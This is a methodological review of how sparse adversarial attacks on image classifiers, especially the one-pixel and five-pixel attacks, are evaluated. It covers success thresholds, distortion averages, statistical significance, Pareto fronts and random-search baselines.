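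In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies and found that they used inconsistent evaluation metrics. They say a good evaluation generally reports success rate, query count or running time, perceptual similarity, and the shift in the model's confidence, but they do not list average distortion.

### Requiring a minimum confidence

Su and colleagues count an attack as successful if any wrong class has the highest probability. A stricter definition also requires the wrong class's probability to exceed a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change a comparison considerably.

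Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, used an image generator to produce pictures that a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels. This isn't a sparse attack, and there is no original image from which to measure distortion, but the researchers counted successes at several thresholds. They tried two search objectives. The first rewards images for which the classifier gives no class a high probability. The second rewards a small gap between the two most likely classes and a low probability for the correct one. For airplanes, the counts were as follows:

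| Required probability of the wrong class | First objective | Second objective | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 305,578 | 358,333 | 1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 83,295 | 265,744 | 3.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 26,077 | 103,491 | 4.0 |

Without a confidence threshold, the two objectives produce similar numbers of successes, but at a threshold of 0.9 the second produces four times as many as the first. This is expected, because the first objective penalises high confidence in any class, including a wrong one. The first objective also produced 18,557 near misses on airplane images, in which the classifier chose the correct label but its two highest probabilities were less than 0.1 apart.

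*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a medical classifier that scores 64 × 64 pixel images of tumour tissue from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis, or cell division). The researchers attacked only images that initially scored above 0.9 if labelled as mitosis, or below 0.1 if labelled as normal. To cross 0.5, the score had to move by at least 0.4, so a success could not come from an image that the classifier was already unsure about.

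For the mitosis images, the researchers report that 3,407 of 3,749 attacks (91%) brought the score below 0.5, but only 895 (24%) brought it below 0.05, the threshold for a confident wrong answer. These figures exclude another 1,594 attacks in which the search stopped at once with little effect. The researchers regard these as failures, and including them lowers the success rates to 64% and 17%.

Confidence loss can expose an error in a success rate, as it does for the attacks on normal images. Korpihalkola and colleagues report that 173 of 205 attacks (84%) raised the score above 0.5. But the median change in score was 0.27, which is too small to lift a score from below 0.1 to above 0.5, so at least half of the attacks must have failed. Perhaps 173 is the number of attacks that stayed below 0.5, which would leave 32 successes. The search also stopped immediately on another 80,520 normal images,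 so the success rate over all normal images is at most about 0.2%.

The search did not account for the size of the colour change, and the colour it chose most often was pure yellow (255, 255, 0). Painting a black pixel yellow gives an average distortion of 170 levels. A 91% success rate at that distortion is not equivalent to 91% at 20 levels, where the colour change is much smaller.

### What the five-pixel search rewards

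The five-pixel attack does control colour change, because its search minimises 0.25 P + 0.75 C, a weighted sum of the true-class probability and the colour change. In the 2018 preprint, Su and colleagues describe C as the average change per modified pixel. In that case C is 3D / 256, where D is the average distortion, and the search minimises

F = 0.25 P + 0.0088 D.

The weights set a limit on distortion. If the classifier starts out certain of the true class, the unaltered image has P = 1 and D = 0, so F = 0.25. Lowering P to zero reduces F by 0.25, which offsets an average distortion of 28.4 levels. Above that, a perturbation scores worse than no perturbation, however well it fools the classifier. All the CIFAR-10 averages in the paper, which range from 14.28 to 25.71 levels, are below this limit. If C were the sum over all five pixels, the limit would be only 5.7 levels, and the reported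 averages would be hard to explain.

Other weights would give other limits:

| Weight on P | Weight on C | Highest average distortion that can pay off (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 85.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 256 (no limit in practice) |

This fits the drastic rise in cost that Su and colleagues saw when they put more weight on P. Putting more weight on C left the true class with a higher probability, but this effect was smaller. They concluded that a low P is much easier to achieve than a low C. Their tables don't compare different weights, so the paper doesn't show how large these effects were.

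The quantity F contains no term for success. Consider three candidates that the search might find for the same image:

| Candidate | True-class probability | Highest wrong-class probability | Average distortion | Label changes? | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | No | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5 | Yes | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 15 | Yes | 0.144 |

The search ranks candidate 1 highest, although it fails. Without candidate 1, it would rank candidate 3 above candidate 2, although candidate 2 also changes the label, with a third of the distortion. Different weights might therefore have given a higher success rate, and the reported distortion isn't the smallest that would have worked. Su and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that their search favours small colour changes over success.

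The search also continues after the label has changed. It stops early only if F falls below 0.007, which requires an average distortion below 0.8 levels even when P is zero. Su and colleagues observed that the runs typically used all 40,000 allowed evaluations.

### Is a gain of one percentage point real?

Differential evolution builds new candidates from scaled differences between old ones, and the scale, or step factor, determines how far the search moves at each step. Su and colleagues tried three values on the All Convolutional Network:

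| Step factor | Success rate | Confidence | Cost (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.63% | 90.86% | 20.32 |
| 0.5 | 71.46% | 89.38% | 24.66 |
| 0.9 | 72.00% | 88.22% | 25.71 |

Raising the step factor from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the success rate by 1.37 points, lowered confidence by 2.64 points and raised the average per-pixel distortion by 27%. The larger factor is therefore better on success rate alone, but the smaller one is better on confidence and distortion. Su and colleagues suggest that small steps refine candidates that already work, while large steps produce quite different ones that need more distortion.

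The gain in success may be noise. Each attack used about 500 randomly selected images. A success rate p over n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 2.0 points for p = 0.71 and n = 500. The difference between two rates from separate samples has a standard error of about 2.9 points, twice the observed gain.

If both runs used the same images, the comparison could be more precise, because only images with different outcomes in the two runs would matter. A gain of 1.37 points is about seven images. That gain would be nearly two standard errors if ten images succeeded only with the larger step factor and three only with the smaller one, but well under one standard error if those counts were 57 and 50. Su and colleagues don't report these counts.

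The standard error of the average distortion depends on how much the distortion varies between images, which the paper doesn't report either. If the standard deviation were 15 levels, the difference of 5.39 levels would be almost five standard errors. The step factor also affects average distortion on every network tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Results that come from different runs

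Su and colleagues then ran two settings on all four networks. The settings differ only in the step factor.

| Network | Step factor | Success rate | Confidence | Cost (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 0.1 | 71.86% | 90.30% | 20.44 |
| All Convolutional Network | 0.5 | 72.29% | 88.68% | 24.64 |
| Network in Network | 0.1 | 72.30% | 83.63% | 14.28 |
| Network in Network | 0.5 | 70.63% | 81.17% | 16.30 |
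| VGG16 | 0.1 | 56.49% | 67.36% | 22.98 |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 61.28% | 73.07% | 24.62 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.1 | 31.87% | 14.88% | 2.36 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.5 | 26.69% | 14.79% | 6.19 |

The smaller step factor gave lower average per-pixel distortion on every network. Its success rate was higher on Network in Network and AlexNet and lower on the other two. The largest differences in success rate, on VGG16 and AlexNet, were about five percentage points, which is less than two standard errors if each step factor was tested on a separate sample of images.

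The paper's abstract combines numbers from different rows of this table. For the All Convolutional Network, it gives the success rate (72.29%) and confidence (88.68%) from the run with a step factor of 0.5, but the distortion (20.44 levels) from the run with a step factor of 0.1. The distortion in the first run was 24.64 levels, so the abstract understates it by 17%. For VGG16, the abstract gives a success rate of 61.28% and a distortion of 22.98 levels, but the run with that success rate had a distortion of 24.62 levels. Only the Network in Network figures come from a single run.

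In the preprint, the abstract's figures for Network in Network also come from two runs. The results for that network changed between the versions, while those for the other networks stayed the same. For the smaller step factor, the preprint gives 77.64% success, 99.92% confidence and an average distortion of 14.76 levels per pixel, while the journal version gives 72.30%, 83.63% and 14.28. In the preprint, the larger step factor had the higher success rate on this network. In the journal version, the smaller one is better on all three measures, so picking the best number from each column happens to give figures from a single run.

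The success rate, confidence and distortion should all come from one run, with the same classifier, images and settings, because combining the best numbers from different runs describes an attack that nobody has run. If the highest success rate and the lowest distortion come from different runs, a paper can report all three numbers for both.

### Low confidence and a very small cost on AlexNet

The average confidence of 14.88% on AlexNet isn't directly comparable with the 90.30% on the All Convolutional Network, because AlexNet chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten. With 1,000 classes, a wrong class can have the highest probability at anything above 0.1%, while with ten it needs more than 10%. An attack can therefore succeed with a confidence as low as 14.88%.

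Su and colleagues interpret the low confidence, 14.88%, as a sign that the attack makes AlexNet's output almost uniform across the classes. The number doesn't support this, because a uniform output would give every class 0.1%, and 14.88% is about 149 times as much. For an image with exactly this confidence, as few as six other classes could share the remaining 85.12%. The classifier might divide the probability among a handful of similar dog breeds, or it might spread the remainder over hundreds of classes. A reader would need more of the probabilities to tell these cases apart.

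The loss of confidence in the correct class is also unknown. If AlexNet originally assigned that class 90% confidence, a typical successful attack lowered it by more than 75 points, but if the confidence started at 16%, the loss may have been only a point or two.

The five-pixel attack's average distortion of 2.36 levels is surprisingly low. The one-pixel attack on AlexNet succeeded on 16.04% of the images with an average distortion of 158 levels. The five-pixel attack succeeded about twice as often, with a total change of only 35 levels, compared with 474 for the one-pixel attack. However, the one-pixel attack did not penalise large colour changes. *Consensus-based optimization* repeated the one-pixel attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and got a similar success rate of 15.4%, but it reports the number of queries, not the distortion.

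The weights in the five-pixel search may explain part of the low distortion per pixel. The limit of 28.4 levels applies when the classifier is certain about the original image, and it falls in proportion to the starting probability. If AlexNet gives the original class a probability of only 30%, a perturbation above 8.5 levels scores worse than no change. Low starting probabilities would therefore push the search towards small changes, and would probably also make the labels easier to change.

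Some labels may have been so unstable that almost any change would have altered them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measured how often a classifier's label changes, without any attack, across a series of frames that are slightly different versions of the same image. AlexNet's label changed in 23.65% of comparisons with Gaussian noise, 30.06% with shot noise and 4.89% with changes in brightness. Most of the benchmark's rates come from comparing consecutive frames, as *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) explains. Noisy frames have no natural order, so *NoisyMix* (2022) uses a modified formula that compares each one with a fixed frame from the same series.

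The noise rates are close to the attack's success rate of 31.87%, but noise affects the whole image, while the attack changes about 0.01% of the pixels. Still, the rates suggest that many ImageNet photographs lie near one of AlexNet's decision boundaries, where a success is only weak evidence that the attack is strong. Su and colleagues could have checked this by reporting the two highest probabilities for each image before the attack. They could also have applied random five-pixel changes of the same size and counted how many labels changed.

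Another possible problem is that AlexNet mislabels many images before any attack. The AlexNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* had an error rate of 43.5% on unaltered photographs. If every wrong label counted as a success, an attack would score about 43.5% without changing a pixel. The reported 31.87% is well below that, so Su and colleagues probably either excluded mislabeled images or compared the new label with AlexNet's original prediction. Their definition of the attack starts from the predicted label, but their description of the success test refers to the true class.

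The number of images is uncertain. The paper gives 250 ImageNet images in describing the experiment, but 150 where it shows the positions of the altered pixels. The larger number is probably right, because the two success rates, 31.87% and 26.69%, match 80 and 67 successes out of 251. With that many images, the standard error of each rate is nearly 3 percentage points.

### Pareto fronts

When several measures matter, there may be no single best setting. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If no other setting dominates a setting, improving it on one measure makes it worse on another. *MOS-Attack* (2025) calls these non-dominated settings the Pareto set and their scores the Pareto front.

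On Network in Network and AlexNet, a step factor of 0.1 gives a higher success rate, higher confidence and lower distortion than 0.5. Neither setting is better on all three measures for the other two networks. On the All Convolutional Network, 0.5 gives a slightly higher success rate but lower confidence and higher distortion. On VGG16, 0.5 gives a higher success rate and higher confidence, but also higher distortion.

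Su and colleagues tested twelve settings on the All Convolutional Network, varying the step factor and how often a new candidate inherits its pixel positions or colours from its parent. Six are on the Pareto front. The setting that raised success to 72.00% with a step factor of 0.9 is not, because four others match or beat its success rate with higher confidence and lower distortion.

Noise can put settings on the Pareto front that don't belong there. The twelve success rates all lie between 70.63% and 72.29%, a range smaller than one standard error. If we treat them as equal, the front shrinks from six settings to one, the setting with 70.63% success, because it has both the highest confidence (90.86%) and the lowest distortion (20.32 levels).

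Combining figures from different rows can also produce a misleading Pareto front. Four of the twelve settings are on the front when only success rate and distortion are compared. The abstract combines 72.29% success with a distortion of 20.44 levels, which no run achieved. Including that combination would push three of the four settings off the front.

A search that minimises a weighted sum, like the five-pixel attack, returns one compromise for each choice of weights. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) notes that such sums often need careful tuning to stop one objective from dominating, and that ranking candidates by Pareto fronts avoids this. Weighted sums can also miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose the true-class probability is 1 with no distortion, 0.6 at 12 levels and 0 at 16 levels. All three options are on the front, but no choice of weights makes the middle one best.

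Some attacks search for the Pareto front directly. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) treats the classifier's confidence, the number of altered pixels and the L2 distance as three separate objectives. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) minimises the number of altered pixels and the size of the change together. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which looks for a single perturbation that works on many images, treats attack strength and low visibility as competing objectives. It also has a version that maximises strength alone, with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

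Recent papers on sparse attacks often report enough numbers to check for dominance, even if they don't plot a front. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) tests attacks on object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image. In one experiment, the goal was to make a detector miss an object by altering at most 0.5% of the pixels. The perceptual distance in the table is a computed score meant to track how different two images look to people.

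| Attack | Success rate | L2 | Perceptual distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 13.0% | 0.041 | 0.244 | 383 |
| Modified Sparse-RS | 13.1% | 0.041 | 0.118 | 423 |
| BlackCAtt (the paper's own attack) | 16.0% | 0.033 | 0.111 | 189 |

BlackCAtt dominates the other two attacks. Neither version of Sparse-RS dominates the other, because the modified version halves the perceptual distance but uses more queries. The paper also tested five attacks that limit L2 instead of the number of pixels. All five had a lower L2 than the attacks in the table, and all but one had a lower perceptual distance. But they succeeded on at most 4.4% of the images, so neither group dominates the other.

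*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports both the number of altered pixels and the success rate. Its pixel-wise attack altered the fewest pixels in every comparison except one. In that comparison, against the network ResNet152, the rival attack altered fewer pixels but didn't reach 100% success. The rival would have looked better on pixel counts alone, but neither attack was better on both measures.

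A curve can show the trade-off in more detail than a table. *SegPAR* (Song et al., 2026) attacks segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel of an image. It plots segmentation accuracy against the sparsity of the attack, with a mark for every 20 steps of the search. A reader can see how much damage each attack does at a given sparsity, as well as its final result.

Researchers can also compare attacks at a single point on the trade-off. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) does this in two ways for dense transfer attacks, which an attacker builds on one model and uses against another. The first comparison gives every attack the same limit of 16 levels per channel value and lets the success rates differ. The second fixes the success rate at about 50% and lets each attack use whatever limit it needs. The paper describes the second as more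 meaningful in practice, because transfer attacks differ in how well they work on the other model.

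## Comparing two attacks on equal terms

An attack with a lower average distortion isn't necessarily the cheaper one, because the two averages may come from different images, pixel limits or amounts of computing. A fair comparison fixes these conditions first and looks at distortion last:

1. Attack the same trained model.
2. Use the same images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack.
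3. Allow the same number of modified pixels.
4. Allow the same number of queries.
5. Apply the same definition of success.
6. Compare the success rates, and then the distortion.

### Why the conditions matter

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the model being attacked. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares Sparse-RS, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, with Sparse-PGD, which follows the model's gradient. On the ImageNet model XCiT-S12, with a limit of 50 pixels, Sparse-PGD left 30.5% of the images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Sparse-RS was stronger on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist Sparse-PGD, where it left 61.4% correctly classified and the better of two Sparse-PGD versions left 80.5%.

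Counting images that the model already misclassifies as successes raises the success rate and lowers the average distortion. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images before the attack, and the attack fools it on 40 of the other 90 with a distortion of 20 levels each. If the 10 count as successes with no distortion, the attack appears to succeed on 50% of the images at an average of 16 levels. The correct figures, based only on the other 90 images, are 44% and 20 levels. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* and *Walking on the Edge*, both by Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), therefore use only images that the model classifies correctly.

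Other papers report robust accuracy, the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The success rate is 1 minus the robust accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. If an attack reduces accuracy from 90% to 45%, the model has lost half of its correct answers, so the success rate is 50%.

Using the same images also allows a more precise test of whether a difference is real. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts the images on which only one of two attacks succeeds and applies the exact McNemar test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the attacks were equally strong. On 2,000 images, its own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), left 58.0% correctly classified, and the standard ensemble left 61.3%. GRS succeeded on 100 images where the ensemble failed, and the ensemble succeeded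 on 33 where GRS failed. The difference of 67 images is almost six times the standard error expected if the attacks were equally strong. If the two rates had come from separate samples of 2,000 images, the same gap would be only about two standard errors.

The pixel limit can reverse a ranking too. In the same paper, Sparse-RS and the projected version of Sparse-PGD left these shares of ImageNet images correctly classified by an ordinary ResNet-50:

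| Pixel limit | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| 50 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Sparse-RS is the stronger attack at 20 pixels and the weaker one at 50 and 100.

A limit on the average number of pixels changed is also much looser than a limit on every image. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) compares attacks built on one ImageNet model and tested on ten others. Two of the attacks, GPG and TSAA, train a neural network to produce the perturbations and aim to change 10% of the pixels on average. Two others, PGD0 and Sparse-PGD, keep every image within a pixel limit.

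| Attack | Success, counting every perturbation | Success, counting only perturbations of at most 10% of the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPG | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| TSAA | 16.4% | 6.4% |
| Sparse-PGD (unprojected) | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| PGD0 | 12.8% | 12.8% |

GPG and TSAA lead in the first column but come last in the second, because over 60% of their perturbations exceed the limit. Song and Jung tested GPG and TSAA on all 50,000 validation images and the other two on a random 5,000. This sampling can't explain the reversal, because a rate of 13% measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

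Song and Jung also separate two ways an attack can improve under a per-image limit. They added a controller to TSAA that adjusts how strongly training favours changing fewer pixels, and the attack's success rate within the 10% limit rose by 9.31 percentage points. A change in the set of images that met the limit accounted for 3.79 points of the gain, and more frequent success on the same images accounted for the other 5.52.

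The query budget affects distortion as well as success. *Walking on the Edge* compares two white-box attacks that look for the smallest L2 change, boundary projection (BP) and the older decoupling direction and norm (DDN). On CIFAR-10, BP had the lower average distortion after 20 gradient computations (0.49 against 0.63 on the 0 to 1 scale), but DDN's was lower after 100 (0.21 against 0.30). *RLGPA* (2026) reports a similar reversal for sparse attacks that use only the predicted label. In a targeted test, its attack did worse than SparseEvo at half the query budget but better at the full budget, where it reached 99.0% success and changed a median of 0.85% of the pixels.

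A query count should include every query used to reach the reported distortion. The black-box attack DeepSearch first finds an image that fools the model, then uses more queries to shrink the perturbation. Its reported average of 247 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network leaves out the queries used for shrinking, but its reported distortion is measured after shrinking.

Attacks that use the same number of queries or gradient computations can take different amounts of time. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts at most 2.3 times as much computation for the standard ensemble as for GRS. On a graphics processor, though, the ensemble's members took 3.7 to 5.0 times as long as GRS when each ran on every image, partly because the official Sparse-RS code is slow. In the same paper, an earlier version of GRS with about the same computing budget as the ensemble was significantly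 stronger on 8 of 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and level on four.

Both attacks also need the same definition of success, including whether it is tested before or after rounding to whole levels. On ImageNet, BP with 20 gradient computations had an average L2 distortion of 1.44 when the researchers rounded only at the end. The distortion fell to 0.41 when they rounded after every step, which let later steps correct the rounding errors, and to 0.35 when the attack also adjusted its steps in advance. All three versions succeeded on every image.

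### How a weaker attack can look cheaper

Even when all these conditions match, comparing average distortions can make the weaker attack look better, because the stronger attack's average includes harder images. In the invented example below, two attacks are each allowed to change five pixels per image in the same ten images. The numbers are average distortions in levels.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
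|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | failed | 20 |
| 6 | failed | 24 |
| 7 | failed | 30 |
| 8 | failed | 34 |
| 9 | failed | failed |
| 10 | failed | failed |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Average over successes | 9 | 17 |
| Average over images 1 to 4 | 9 | 7 |

Attack A's average distortion is about half of attack B's, although B needs less on every image that A fools. Averaging only over the images that both attacks fool corrects the comparison and gives 9 levels for A and 7 for B.

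*DeepSearch* gives an example of this correction. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the rival attack QL-NES fooled the model on 52.8% of the images with an average L-infinity distortion rate of 1.24%, while DeepSearch fooled it on all of them with an average of 1.64%. On the images where both attacks succeeded, DeepSearch averaged 1.2%, slightly less than QL-NES, so it averaged about 2.1% on the images where QL-NES failed. Both attacks are dense, but the same correction works for sparse ones.

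The images on which both attacks fool the model are mostly easy ones, so a comparison limited to them may not hold for harder images. If the two attacks rarely fool the model on the same images, few will be left to compare.

With three or more attacks, pairwise comparisons can even go in a circle. Suppose that each of three attacks fools the model on two of three images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
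|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | failed |
| 2 | failed | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | failed | 10 |

Attacks A, B and C have the same success rate and the same average distortion, and each pair of attacks has only one image on which both succeed. On those images, A needs less distortion than B, B needs less than C, and C needs less than A.

### Success within a distortion limit

A curve of success against distortion avoids these problems by keeping the failures in the calculation. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* and *Walking on the Edge* both use such a curve, which they call the operating characteristic. For a distortion limit D and N correctly classified images, it is

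P(D) = (number of images fooled with a distortion of at most D) / N.

The curve starts at zero, or at the share of images that need no change if a study includes them, and rises to the overall success rate. A failed attack never adds to it, however high the limit. For the ten-image example, it has these values:

| Distortion limit (levels) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% |
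| 15 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 40% | 70% |
| 40 | 40% | 80% |

B does at least as well as A at every distortion limit. If the curves crossed, the better attack would depend on the limit. The full curve contains more information than the success rate and the average distortion, both of which a reader can compute from it.

*Walking on the Edge* also reports a single point on each curve, the success rate within a chosen distortion limit. In several pairs of attacks in its results, the attack with the lower average distortion has the lower success rate within that limit. Distortion here is the L2 distance on the 0 to 1 scale. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

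| Test and L2 limit | Attack | Success rate | Average distortion | Success within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 2 | DDN, 20 steps | 82% | 1.40 | 70% |
| | BP, 20 steps | 100% | 1.45 | 86% |
| MNIST, network trained to resist DDN, limit 2 | DDN, 20 steps | 29% | 1.68 | 20% |
| | BP, 20 steps | 99% | 2.69 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 0.7 | Carlini and Wagner, 1 × 100 steps | 87% | 0.38 | 76% |
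| | Carlini and Wagner, 5 × 20 steps | 99% | 0.56 | 81% |

In the second pair, DDN's average distortion is 38% lower than BP's, but DDN succeeds on fewer images within the limit. The third pair compares two settings of one attack with the same number of steps. One setting uses a single weight to balance distortion against success, and the other tries five. The single-weight setting gives a lower average only because it fails on more images.

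For sparse attacks, the horizontal axis can show average distortion in levels if every attack modifies the same number of pixels. If the counts differ, a researcher can plot the total change (L1) or draw a separate curve for each pixel count.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-distortion attacks

The curve is easiest to interpret for minimum-distortion attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model. A fixed-budget attack instead tries to fool the model within a limit chosen by the experimenter. Staying well below that limit has no benefit, so the size of the attack's perturbations mostly reflects the experimenter's choice.

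*Walking on the Edge* reports that I-FGSM, a fixed-budget attack, succeeded on every ImageNet image with an average L2 distortion of 4.90, but on none with a distortion of 1 or less. BP, which minimises distortion, succeeded on 96% of the images with a distortion of 1 or less after 20 steps. The comparison is fair only if I-FGSM was also run with small distortion limits.

Both 2019 papers therefore run each fixed-budget attack several times with different limits. They count the attack as successful on an image if any run succeeds, and use the smallest distortion among the successful runs. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, a fixed-budget attack run this way had an average L2 distortion of 1.80 on an ImageNet model, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises distortion, averaged 4.91. Both succeeded on at least 99% of the images. Repeated runs of a fixed-budget attack may therefore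 produce less distortion than an attack designed to minimise it.

The same rule could make average distortion more informative for attacks that let a pixel take any colour. A researcher could run a five-pixel attack with the change to each channel capped at 16, 32, 64, 128 and 255 levels in turn, and keep the successful perturbation with the lowest average. The query count should include all five runs for each image. More closely spaced caps could lower the average further.

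Some attacks, such as σ-zero, minimise the number of modified pixels, which σ-zero does through a smooth approximation of the L0 norm. To compare it with attacks that have a fixed pixel limit, researchers can count how often it succeeds within that limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares σ-zero with GRS in this way and finds that the gap between them depends strongly on the test. On nine CIFAR-10 models designed to resist other kinds of attack, with a limit of 20 pixels, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the images correctly classified, and GRS left 3% to 12%. On one ImageNet model with a limit of 50 pixels, σ-zero left 6.9% and GRS left 6.7%.

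### Random search as a control

A random baseline shows how much of an attack's success comes from its search method. If random changes fool the model almost as often, the success says more about the model than about the attack. In the one-pixel paper, Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random changes to a single pixel:

| Network | Differential evolution | Random search | Confidence, differential evolution | Confidence, random search |
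|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 79.40% | 87.73% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 75.02% | 75.83% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 65.25% | 59.90% |

Random search reached almost three quarters of the optimised attack's success rate on the All Convolutional Network, but only a quarter on VGG16. A high one-pixel success rate on the first network is therefore weaker evidence of a good search method than a similar rate on VGG16.

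However, the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image, each changing one random pixel to a random colour, but also states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If both methods had 80,000 tries, the gap would be good evidence for differential evolution, but if random search had only 100, much of the gap could come from its smaller budget. For example, if one random change in 10,000 works on a given image, 100 tries have about a 1% chance of finding one, while 80,000 tries are almost certain to.

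Random search also has higher confidence on the All Convolutional Network, although it succeeds less often. This may be another effect of selection, since images on which random changes work may be ones the network easily mistakes for another class. But the two methods also record confidence differently. Random search keeps the highest wrong-class probability among its tries, while differential evolution stops once the target class exceeds 50%. On VGG16, however, random search has the lower confidence.

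Su and colleagues do not report the distortion of the random search, but its typical size can be estimated. If the new colour values are uniformly random between 0 and 255, the expected change to a channel with original value v is (v² + (255 − v)²) / 510 levels. This is about 64 for a mid-range value and 127.5 for a value of 0 or 255. The optimised attack averaged 123 to 145 levels on these three networks, so it usually made larger changes than a random colour would. A proper comparison would also need the distortion of the random changes that fool the model, which may be larger than typical.

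Attacks on more than one pixel should be compared with a random search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps each swap that helps. Beating a search that picks a whole new set of pixels on each try would prove very little, because such a search almost never succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* works out a simplified case in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and must include at least ten useful ones. Choosing 20 new pixels at random each time succeeds at most once in about 70 million tries, while swapping one pixel at a time takes about 300 steps.

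A researcher can also randomise one part of an attack at a time. In the paper's tests on five CIFAR-10 configurations, an earlier version of GRS failed on 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images when it chose pixels at random instead of using the gradient. Choosing extreme colours at random instead of using the gradient increased failures by 0.9 to 2.5 points. GRS also accepts only changes that help, a rule that doesn't depend on the gradient. Removing this rule had the largest effect, increasing failures by 11.5 to 29.2 points.

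### The same attack on two versions of CIFAR-10

The success rates in the random-search table come from a modified version of the CIFAR-10 test set, published by the data science site Kaggle. It contains 300,000 images, some of them rotated, blurred, clipped or duplicated, or with a few bad pixels added. When Su and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on the original test set, the rates were much lower:

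| Network | Kaggle version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The network with the lowest attack success rate also changed, from VGG16 on the Kaggle images to the All Convolutional Network on the original ones. The All Convolutional Network's rate was almost nine percentage points below the next lowest, a gap of about three standard errors with 500 images per test.

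The experiments also differed in image selection and network architecture. On the original set, the researchers attacked only images the network classified correctly, while on the Kaggle set they included misclassified images and treated the network's prediction as the true label. They also removed one layer from Network in Network and one normalisation step from the All Convolutional Network.

The misclassified images can explain only a small part of the drop. The All Convolutional Network was 86.94% accurate on the Kaggle set, so about 13% of the attacked images were probably misclassified. Even if the attack had succeeded on every one of them, its success rate on the rest would have been about 64%, still far above 22.60%. Most of the drop must come from differences in the images, the network or other settings. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are more accurate and more confident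 on the original images, which would make the predicted labels harder to change.

How untargeted success was counted probably mattered less. On the Kaggle set, an image counted as fooled if any of nine targeted attacks succeeded. On the original set, the success rates from this method and from a direct untargeted attack differed by at most 3.2 percentage points. For the All Convolutional Network, the rates were 22.67% and 22.60%.

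The paper reports average distortion only for the Kaggle experiment, so the figure of 123 levels for the All Convolutional Network goes with the 68.71% success rate, not the 22.60% rate on the original images. The average on the original images could be higher if they need larger changes, or lower if the attack succeeds only on the easiest ones.

### One pixel against 30 and 1,024

Su and colleagues also compare their attack on the original CIFAR-10 images with two earlier attacks. The local search attack (LSA) changes about 30 pixels, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel.

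| Attack | Network | Pixels changed | Success rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | Network in Network | 1 | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| LSA | Network in Network | 33 | 97.89% | 72% |
| FGSM | Network in Network | 1,024 | 93.67% | 93% |
| One-pixel | VGG16 | 1 | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| LSA | VGG16 | 30 | 97.98% | 77% |
| FGSM | VGG16 | 1,024 | 90.93% | 90% |

The one-pixel attack changes far fewer pixels but succeeds about a third as often. The table doesn't report distortion, so it shows the size of each attack's changes only by pixel count. It also doesn't show whether the earlier attacks used the same images and trained networks. Its caption suggests that one pixel is enough for most natural images, which fits the Kaggle results but not the table's rates of 35.20% and 31.40%.

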